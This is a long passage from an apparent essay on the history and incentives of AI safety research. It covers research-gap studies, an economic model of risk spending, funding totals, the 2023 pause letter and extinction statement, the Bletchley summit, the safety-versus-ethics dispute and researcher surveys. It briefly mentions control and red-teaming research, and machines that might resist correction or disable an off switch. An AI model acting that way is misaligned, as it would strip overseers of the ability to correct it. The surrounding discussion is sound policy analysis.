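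In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined what kinds of risk companies study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, which made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Companies differed from universities in the subjects they studied, concentrating on training and testing models before release. Few company papers dealt with what happens once millions of people use the models.

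Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of a set of high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Six company papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour. None covered addiction or the relationships some users form with chatbots, even though families had already sued over such relationships. The count is based on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it misses papers that describe these problems in other words, but it would have to miss a great many for the subjects to be common.

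Strauss and colleagues give two explanations. The first is commercial: a company that documents harm from its own product gives evidence to people who might sue it, and outsiders can't do the research instead because they don't have the company's records of how people use its models. The second is intellectual. They think that a concern with existential risk has drawn attention to what models might do by themselves one day and away from present harms, and they name Russell's centre at Berkeley as one source of that influence. On this view the neglected consequences of success are not the ones Russell has in mind. (The dispute between researchers on safety and ethics came into the open in 2023.)

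Commercial incentives can also leave gaps in research on existential risk. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found no company papers on control. When the study appeared on LessWrong, a commenter pointed this out and added that companies seemed to have little reason to write any. The conference count included nine papers on control from all sources.

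Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have been protecting its competitive position after changing from a research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models. If companies keep publishing less, counts based on publications will cover a shrinking share of the most important work.

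### How much an economist would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate an answer, starting from the value the American government places on a life. Officials use a figure of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000).

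Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when people stayed home and businesses closed. Jones takes this as a sign that societies will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of death, though he doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and spends part of it, *x*, on reducing the risk from AI. The rest goes on ordinary consumption. AI is coming in any case, and at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main version, it either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible:

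*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*

The first part is the satisfaction from consuming now. In the second part, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, so 1 − *δ*(*x*) is the chance of surviving. *V* is the value of survivors' future lives, and *β* reduces it slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more lowers the first part and raises the second. The best amount is the one at which the value of the consumption lost by spending another dollar equals the value of the safety gained. The main version gives no weight to people not yet born, so the result doesn't depend on any view about distant generations.

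The result then depends on how *δ* falls as spending rises, which Jones has to guess. His main version assumes a 1% risk if nobody spends anything, half of which would remain whatever people did. Spending a whole year's output would halve the other half, and each further year's output would halve what was left of it.

With these guesses, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years' output, enough to remove two-thirds of the removable risk and lower the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if people can remove only a fifth of the initial risk. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation the size of the present population.

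Because the guesses are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk was at least 1% of output a year in 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. The average was 8.1%. The 1% figure is therefore a cautious summary of the results, not a minimum that held in every run. Gilson (2026), in an article from Stanford's business school, puts 1% of current American output at more than $310 billion a year.

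The size of these recommendations is hard to reconcile with the paper's own starting point. With annual output of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The reason appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Its equations measure income and spending in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of safety tenfold relative to its cost.

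Using the same units for both changes the result a great deal. With Jones's main guesses, the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. The same would be true in most of the 10 million runs. But the result is very sensitive to the initial risk. If the other guesses stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once it passes about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount under the corrected equations is about 8% of output a year. Five per cent is the lower of two median estimates that Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers.

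The result also depends on the shape of the curve, which assumes that the first billion dollars would reduce the risk hardly more than the tenth billion. If a few cheap projects could remove much of the danger, they would be worth paying for even at a risk of 1%, while a programme costing hundreds of billions might not be. Under the model, people who think the risk is several per cent, and that money can reduce it, have ordinary economic reasons to want very large spending. The model gives much less support to the claim that even people who think the risk is small should accept spending 1% of output.

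### How much people actually spend

Philanthropic spending is the easiest part to trace. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder in this area. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for AI safety, security and related training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. The organization committed slightly more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025.

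The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, including Coefficient Giving. Their figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and many of the entries are guesses from public information. Ten years earlier, Farquhar estimated total AI safety spending at perhaps $6.6 million.

One per cent of American output, about $310 billion, is roughly 170 times the expected total for 2026. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the total omits spending by companies and governments, and nobody has published a reliable figure for either. If they together spent ten times as much as the philanthropists, the total would be about $20 billion, still only a sixteenth of the 1%. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The current total is small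 enough to make this plausible for anyone who puts the risk at several per cent, even if the 1% figure is wrong.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The commitments run over several years, and some of the computers will answer customers' questions or run safety experiments, so the sum is not a budget for capabilities research. It does indicate the scale on which companies expect to spend.

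Research is limited by people as well as money. Coefficient Giving describes its own staff's time as its main constraint, and finds more promising projects than people to work on them. A government that started spending $310 billion a year tomorrow would have trouble finding enough researchers to pay, at least at first. That is a reason to train people early, which Coefficient Giving already funds.

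### What papers are praised for

Researchers also need publications, citations and jobs, so they choose what to work on partly by what reviewers admire. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues published *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a study of 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper sentence by sentence and recorded what its authors presented as good about their work.

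The papers most often praised performance, meaning better results on some task. They also stressed efficiency, novelty and success on new data. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed any harm it might do. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

An author can think about harm without mentioning it, and a proof about how fast an algorithm runs may have no obvious consequences to discuss. Highly cited papers are also unusual by definition, but students read and imitate them. A student of these 100 would have learned that a good paper beats the previous best result and need not discuss its consequences. Russell says something similar about the field as a whole.

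In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering both good and bad effects on society. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of these statements. The topics included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but the statements varied widely in how specific they were and how certain they sounded.

Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues gathered all the statements from the conference and compared how willing authors in different fields and institutions were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that organisers need to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance, and be more open about how they use the statements. By then, NeurIPS had already replaced the required statement with a checklist, in 2021.

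The requirement's weakness was that authors write the statement after finishing the research, so it can change how they describe a project but not whether they start it. A vague statement takes little effort and does no harm to a paper with good results. Safety papers made up 0.7% of the three conferences' output in both 2020 and 2021. These figures show no sign that the rule moved people into safety research, though one would not expect a new rule to work within a year, and researchers outside safety may have learned something from writing their statements.

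The large increase came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370. By then researchers had a powerful and popular system to study in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and they could easily show a model doing something its makers had forbidden. More than 280 of the conference safety papers are on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults. This work fits the old standards well because it has a clear task and a score, and a new attack can beat the last one. Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated measurements and about 1% studied people. The field seems to have accepted safety research mainly when it could be done as ordinary machine learning.

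### Jobs in industry

Many researchers have moved to companies. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 reported that in 2011 about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, and about the same share stayed in universities. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% stayed in universities.

This kind of move changes who chooses the research questions and gives companies more influence over what the rest of the field admires. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers averaged 22. Google DeepMind's papers had more citations in total than those of the four most-cited universities combined.

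The effect on safety research is less clear than the effect on universities. Companies have the newest models, the computers to run large experiments and the money to hire safety staff, and some questions about advanced systems are very hard to study from outside. A researcher who leaves a university to work on alignment at Anthropic may get more done there, but may also find it harder to publish a result that makes the company look bad. Finke mentions that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind said they had trouble getting resources and permission to publish. This is second-hand evidence from a few people, but it is what one would expect from the incentives.

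### Competition between companies

Russell's explanation has moved towards competition. In 2019 he complained of too little thought, but he now thinks the people in charge have considered the danger and carry on anyway. In the February 2026 interview that Bove reported, he said he believed the heads of the main AI companies would like to slow down, but that none could do it alone because their investors would replace them. He blamed governments for allowing private companies to play Russian roulette with everybody's lives.

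Jones tells Gilson that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table gives invented scores for one of two companies. Higher scores are better for that company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by racing. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and score 1, although they could have scored 3 each by slowing down. A promise to slow down would not help, because each would do better by breaking it. They would need an outside authority that could punish whoever broke it.

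But the race may not have this structure. If a company racing alone could also lose control of its machine, the 4 in the table might be a 2. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it was sure the other would, and they would mainly need a way to check. Russell's account of leaders who want to stop fits this second version better. Jones's account fits the first, since he imagines each company telling itself that it is safer than its rivals and should therefore stay in the race. Inspections might be enough if Russell is right, but only enforceable penalties might work if Jones is.

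Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence of how an AI company sees its choices. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. It also says that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. That September, its chief executive publicly called for a coordinated slowdown, which is consistent with this position. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that could hurt their business, so the prospectus may overstate the threat from rivals. But it would be odd for managers to tell investors that racing was essential if they thought they could safely stop.

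Competition explains part of the imbalance, because it gives companies a reason to hurry, keep results private and prefer safety work that also improves their products. It cannot explain why so few university researchers studied these risks before 2020, when most of them had no products to sell or rivals to worry about. For them, the habits that Birhane and colleagues described are the more likely cause.

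## Open letters and the dispute over present and future harms, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft soon built a similar system into its search engine, Bing. Until then, most people knew advanced AI only from films or the warnings of public figures. Now anyone with a web browser could ask a machine for a poem or a legal argument, and see it make up facts. ChatGPT gave new evidence to people with different worries. Those who feared a loss of control pointed to how quickly such systems were improving, while those who studied bias and misinformation pointed to how many people were already using them.

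The two groups soon began to argue about which worry deserved public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, write that this dispute gained prominence after ChatGPT's release but grew out of an older concern that misguided fears about AI would divert resources. Lanier had made a related complaint in 2014 that myths about AI hid the people whose work made it function.

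### The request for a pause

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue.

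The letter's premise was that advanced AI calls for careful planning and that "this level of planning and management is not happening". This is very close to Russell's complaint. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Bengio and the heads of several AI organisations. Russell defended the letter in The Guardian on 2 April. *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a summary from his own Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives his conclusion that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

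The 2023 letter asked companies to stop work they were spending heavily on, whereas the 2015 letter had called for more research, which required no sacrifice from the signatories. The institute cited the biologists' pause of the 1970s as a precedent. Unlike the AI panel of 2009, the signatories of the 2023 letter had a particular experiment to stop, the training of the next large model.

It was harder to say which models the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had made clear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The institute replied that training computation is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Inspectors could check this threshold fairly easily, but a company could stay below it and still build a better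 model by improving its methods.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false because people shared the letter on social media before its planned release and others maliciously added names. The institute then tightened its checks.

The pause did not happen. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter made headlines but had no impact on the industry's pace. The institute had believed that the laboratories would like a pause and kept going only because of their rivals. If so, they needed assurance that everyone would stop, which a letter could not provide. The institute could point to political effects, such as UNESCO's use of the letter to urge governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. Russell also thought the letter had made governments more receptive.

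### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig signed the statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. No leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed when the Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

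The statement's declared aims were to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. It achieved both. Afterward, nobody could plausibly describe fear of extinction as a view held only outside AI research.

But the sentence contains no probability, no explanation of how extinction might happen and no policy. One signatory might put the risk at 1% and want more research, while another might think extinction likely and want companies to stop. Surveys are a better way to find out how researchers rank their worries. A sceptic would learn from the sentence that many experts disagreed with him, but would find no argument to answer. It therefore added little to deliberation, although it gave people a strong reason to start.

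### The summit at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government convened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing and Good had worked. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

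In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatory governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They mentioned problems of control and said that nobody fully understood what these models could do. They also listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, and called all of these issues "critically important".

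The declaration set no binding limits, but the governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, and to develop policies and safety tests for them. For bias, privacy and the other listed concerns, they only welcomed efforts under way elsewhere.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not listed. The summit led to further summits and the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence.

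Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, and the signatories included Amnesty International and Mozilla. They complained that the summit was a "closed door event" focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while algorithms were already being used to fire people and unfairly profile them for loans.

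US Vice President Kamala Harris raised a similar theme in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she suggested that the harm is "existential" for an old man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his health plan, and for a family when biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the full spectrum of risks, including threats to humanity as a whole.

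Harris used "existential" in a different sense from the people who had signed the May statement. Her examples show that a harm can be total for the person who suffers it, which is a good reason to act on it. They don't help a government decide how to divide its time between a certain harm that affects thousands and an uncertain one that might affect everybody.

Russell seems to have been satisfied with at least some of the official response. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that December, he thanked the Senate for its "serious and bipartisan engagement". This may have been partly courtesy, but four years earlier he had found mostly denial.

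### The charge of distraction

The first full objection to the pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The letter cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots", first in its list of evidence. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March that the letter steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, data theft, synthetic media that spread prejudice, and the concentration of power.

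Gebru and colleagues also objected to the way the letter described machines. They argued that if people talk about AI as a mind that might turn on them, they may trust its output too much and blame the machine, rather than its makers, for harm. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They thought the people most affected, such as artists and the workers who filter disturbing material, should have a say in the decisions.

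Others argued that such warnings benefit the companies. Alex Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that executives hinted at an apocalypse and then made "toothless voluntary commitments" at the White House. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute where Gebru and Hanna worked, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Nature's editors also criticized such warnings that summer, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply to them.

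Altman and Zuckerberg were calling for regulations against misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. In *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders added the economic argument that such rules, being expensive to follow, would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

The objection is most persuasive when it leaves open whether AI could cause extinction. Suppose a legislature has one afternoon to discuss AI and invites the head of a large company, who says that future models might be catastrophic. The members spend the afternoon on tests for future models, and nobody asks whose work the company copied to train its current one. The company gains a reputation for being responsible and having a powerful product, and it may also get rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This could happen even if the executive was sincere and the danger was real.

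Some of the critics' claims were weaker. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. But the signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and had called for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison holds up poorly now that AI agents do so well on computer tasks such as those in OSWorld.

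The evidence that AI companies want heavy rules to keep out competitors is mixed. Schneier and Sanders also report that American companies lobbied the European Union to exempt general-purpose AI from its tightest regulations, which a company seeking such rules would be unlikely to do. It looks more like the behaviour of companies that favour regulation in general but resist specific rules. Even if every executive who repeated the argument about machines with badly chosen objectives were insincere, critics would still need to answer it, and it is decades older than any of these companies.

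The organisers of both texts denied that people had to choose between addressing present and future harms. The institute wrote that discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs were also deeply concerning and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter proposing three American policies to deal with both kinds of harm together. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the May press release that industry and governments should confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. These replies show that one person can care about both, but not how an organisation will divide limited time between them. At Bletchley, governments spent most of their time on frontier models.

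That still does not prove that one subject displaced the other. Proof would require knowing what Sunak would have done if nobody had warned him about extinction. He might have held a summit on unfair dismissal by algorithm, or no summit on AI at all.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, collected the complaints each camp made about the other. Ethics researchers said the safety camp was a narrow, privileged group whose priorities drew money away from people already suffering. Safety researchers replied that their opponents used words like "fearmongering" in place of arguments, and that working only on present harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues warned that both pictures were caricatures, since many researchers fit neither camp.

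Bristow and colleagues suggest that much of the quarrel stems from disagreement about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. People who consider this risk negligible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, and may suspect the motives of those who ask for more. Bristow and colleagues also find that the camps differ in their values. One tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the other gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Both differences are open to argument, but neither camp can resolve them by exposing who funds the other.

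### What headlines do to people's worries

One part of the objection can be tested. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who have just read about it should worry less about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

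The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on the existential risks of AI, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

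The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column shows whether the result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running multiple tests, which makes chance findings more likely.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
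| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on views of immediate harms were increases, though only one was clearly more than chance. The only sign of distraction was the seventh effect, a decrease in the perceived impact of immediate harms. This decrease did not reappear in the larger third experiment, whose published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

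The two results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference between the experiments may have affected them. In the second experiment, each participant rated only one statement of each kind, while in the third each rated all of them. Only the second included Britons. Still, a large distraction effect looks unlikely on this evidence, and the researchers had no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced the result with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

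In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm similarly, which is odd if they were comparing human extinction with biased decisions. They may have considered how much each outcome would matter to people like themselves, or given high numbers to anything bad. Either way, the impact ratings are a poor guide to how people would weigh the two kinds of harm.

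These experiments measured what individuals thought soon after reading five headlines. They can't show the effects of years of coverage, and the participants had already lived with ChatGPT for more than a year. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi have answered the claim about public concern, but the open letter to Sunak complained about an agenda and a guest list. Someone can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to take something else off it, and parliamentary committees and foundations have limited hearings and money. To test the objection in these cases, researchers would need to follow what editors, committees and funders dropped as they took up extinction.

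People who want action on extinction risk may have reason to talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rose when the messages dealt with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have a practical interest in what persuades. If they are right, attention to present harms may lead people to consider extinction risk, although each camp fears that the other's concerns will draw attention away from its own.

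### Who writes papers with whom

The division also appears in the research literature. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 terms, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either field. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

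They classified authors the same way, from the terms in all their papers, and drew a network linking any two who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper. Of the links, 83.1% joined people in the same group.

Safety researchers had 73.5% of their co-authorship links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. These figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. About 83% of links therefore stayed within a field, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

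But the three percentages fit together exactly only if every author belongs to one field or the other, and 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both. The 83.1% seems either to leave out these mixed authors' links or to count each of these authors on one side. It doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that over four in five collaborations are between people who focus exclusively on safety or ethics. The "mixed" label may not mean much, though, since it would include a safety researcher who once wrote about data privacy.

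Their other measures show a milder division. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were randomly shuffled. Yet such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people link the fields, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

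Co-authors have to agree on what the problem is and what would count as evidence before they can publish. People who never write together can leave these questions unsettled, and their disagreements may then appear in open letters and newspaper articles, where nobody has to reply. This is the best reason to think the 83.1% figure matters for the quality of debate. But the network doesn't show who reads, cites or argues with whom, and two groups that seldom write papers together, such as heart surgeons and psychiatrists, aren't necessarily in conflict.

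### Joining the two agendas

The two sides agreed on more policy than their tone suggested. Gebru and colleagues endorsed the pause letter's call for watermarks that identify synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed the same measure in 2021. Both groups wanted developers to be accountable for harm and objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Laws on disclosure, audits and liability could help address either present or future harms. A regulator who can inspect a company's training data and test results can look for both racial bias and signs of deception. The groups that wrote to Sunak similarly said that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. This argument is more convincing for institutions than for technical methods, since a law against unfair dismissal would not stop a machine from disabling its off switch.

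In 2025, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, said it took long-term risks seriously. But it objected to giving superintelligence outsized attention when existing models already needed urgent governance.

Roytburg and Miller propose that researchers share tests, meetings and methods. A test might require a model both to resist attempts to make it break its rules and to treat different groups fairly. Conferences could hold joint sessions for papers that technical and social scientists write together, with reviewers from both fields. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings could help an auditor find out why a hiring program rejects certain applicants. Ethics researchers, in turn, know how to involve affected people in design, which could help to decide whose values a machine should follow, a question that alignment research often leaves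 vague.

Exchanging methods is the most promising of these, because each side gets something it needs without first having to agree about extinction. A shared test is riskier, because if it combines fairness and resistance to attack in a single score, a very high result on one could offset a failure on the other. Its designers would have to require models to pass both.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety should be defined more broadly. They say that equating it with existential risk excludes researchers who enter the field for other reasons, misleads the public and provokes resistance from people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh had herself signed the extinction statement. Their review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found that safety research dealt largely with practical problems in current systems.

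This is partly because their search terms included "robust", which brought in a lot of ordinary work on reliability. Of the eight kinds of risk they found, the most common was noisy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers questions such as whether a machine will accept correction and what it does if it can rewrite its own code. Their broad definition would make it easier for the two camps to work together, but like ETO's, it would also include a lot of work that has little to do with the problem Russell was worried about.

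## What AI researchers say when surveyed, 2016 to 2026

The open letters of 2023 showed that many AI researchers feared a catastrophe, but people choose whether to sign a letter, so the signatures could not show how common the fear was. To find that out, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 738 researchers who took part in 2022 and the 2,778 in 2023. It came out in a journal in October 2025, two years after the last responses.

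Some respondents read a summary of a 2014 reply to Lanier in which Russell warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". They then rated how important and how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on now. In 2023, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern, and in both years respondents rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents did in 2016.

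Many of these researchers may think, like LeCun, that it is too early to make progress on the problem. Others may avoid it because it is hard. But someone who called Russell's problem "as valuable" as the average problem in AI could still want many more people to work on it, since safety papers made up only 1.5% of those at the three main conferences in 2023.

Grace and colleagues also asked a question closer to Russell's complaint, about whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did at the time. The share who said it should was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first increase is too large to be due to chance, but the second could be. Safety research grew over these years, so respondents in 2023 wanted an increase from a higher level.

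Most researchers therefore agreed with Russell that work on risks deserved a higher priority, though not necessarily about which risks. Half of those asked in 2023 saw a version of the question that included bias among its examples, and this made no difference to the answers. A researcher who worried only about biased hiring software could have answered "much more" without accepting Russell's claims about superintelligence.

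### The 5% chance of extinction

Half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more, which was the result that made headlines. AI Impacts asked about this in four ways. Nearly everyone answered the first question in the table, and each person also received one of the other three at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
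|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction, assuming that machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third outcome is one way for the second to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the people who rated it gave a median twice as high. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but because most people answer in round numbers, a small shift around the halfway point moves the median from 5% to 10%. The 5% figure is better read as a low but far from negligible chance than as a measurement.

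Wording made a much larger difference to other answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower.

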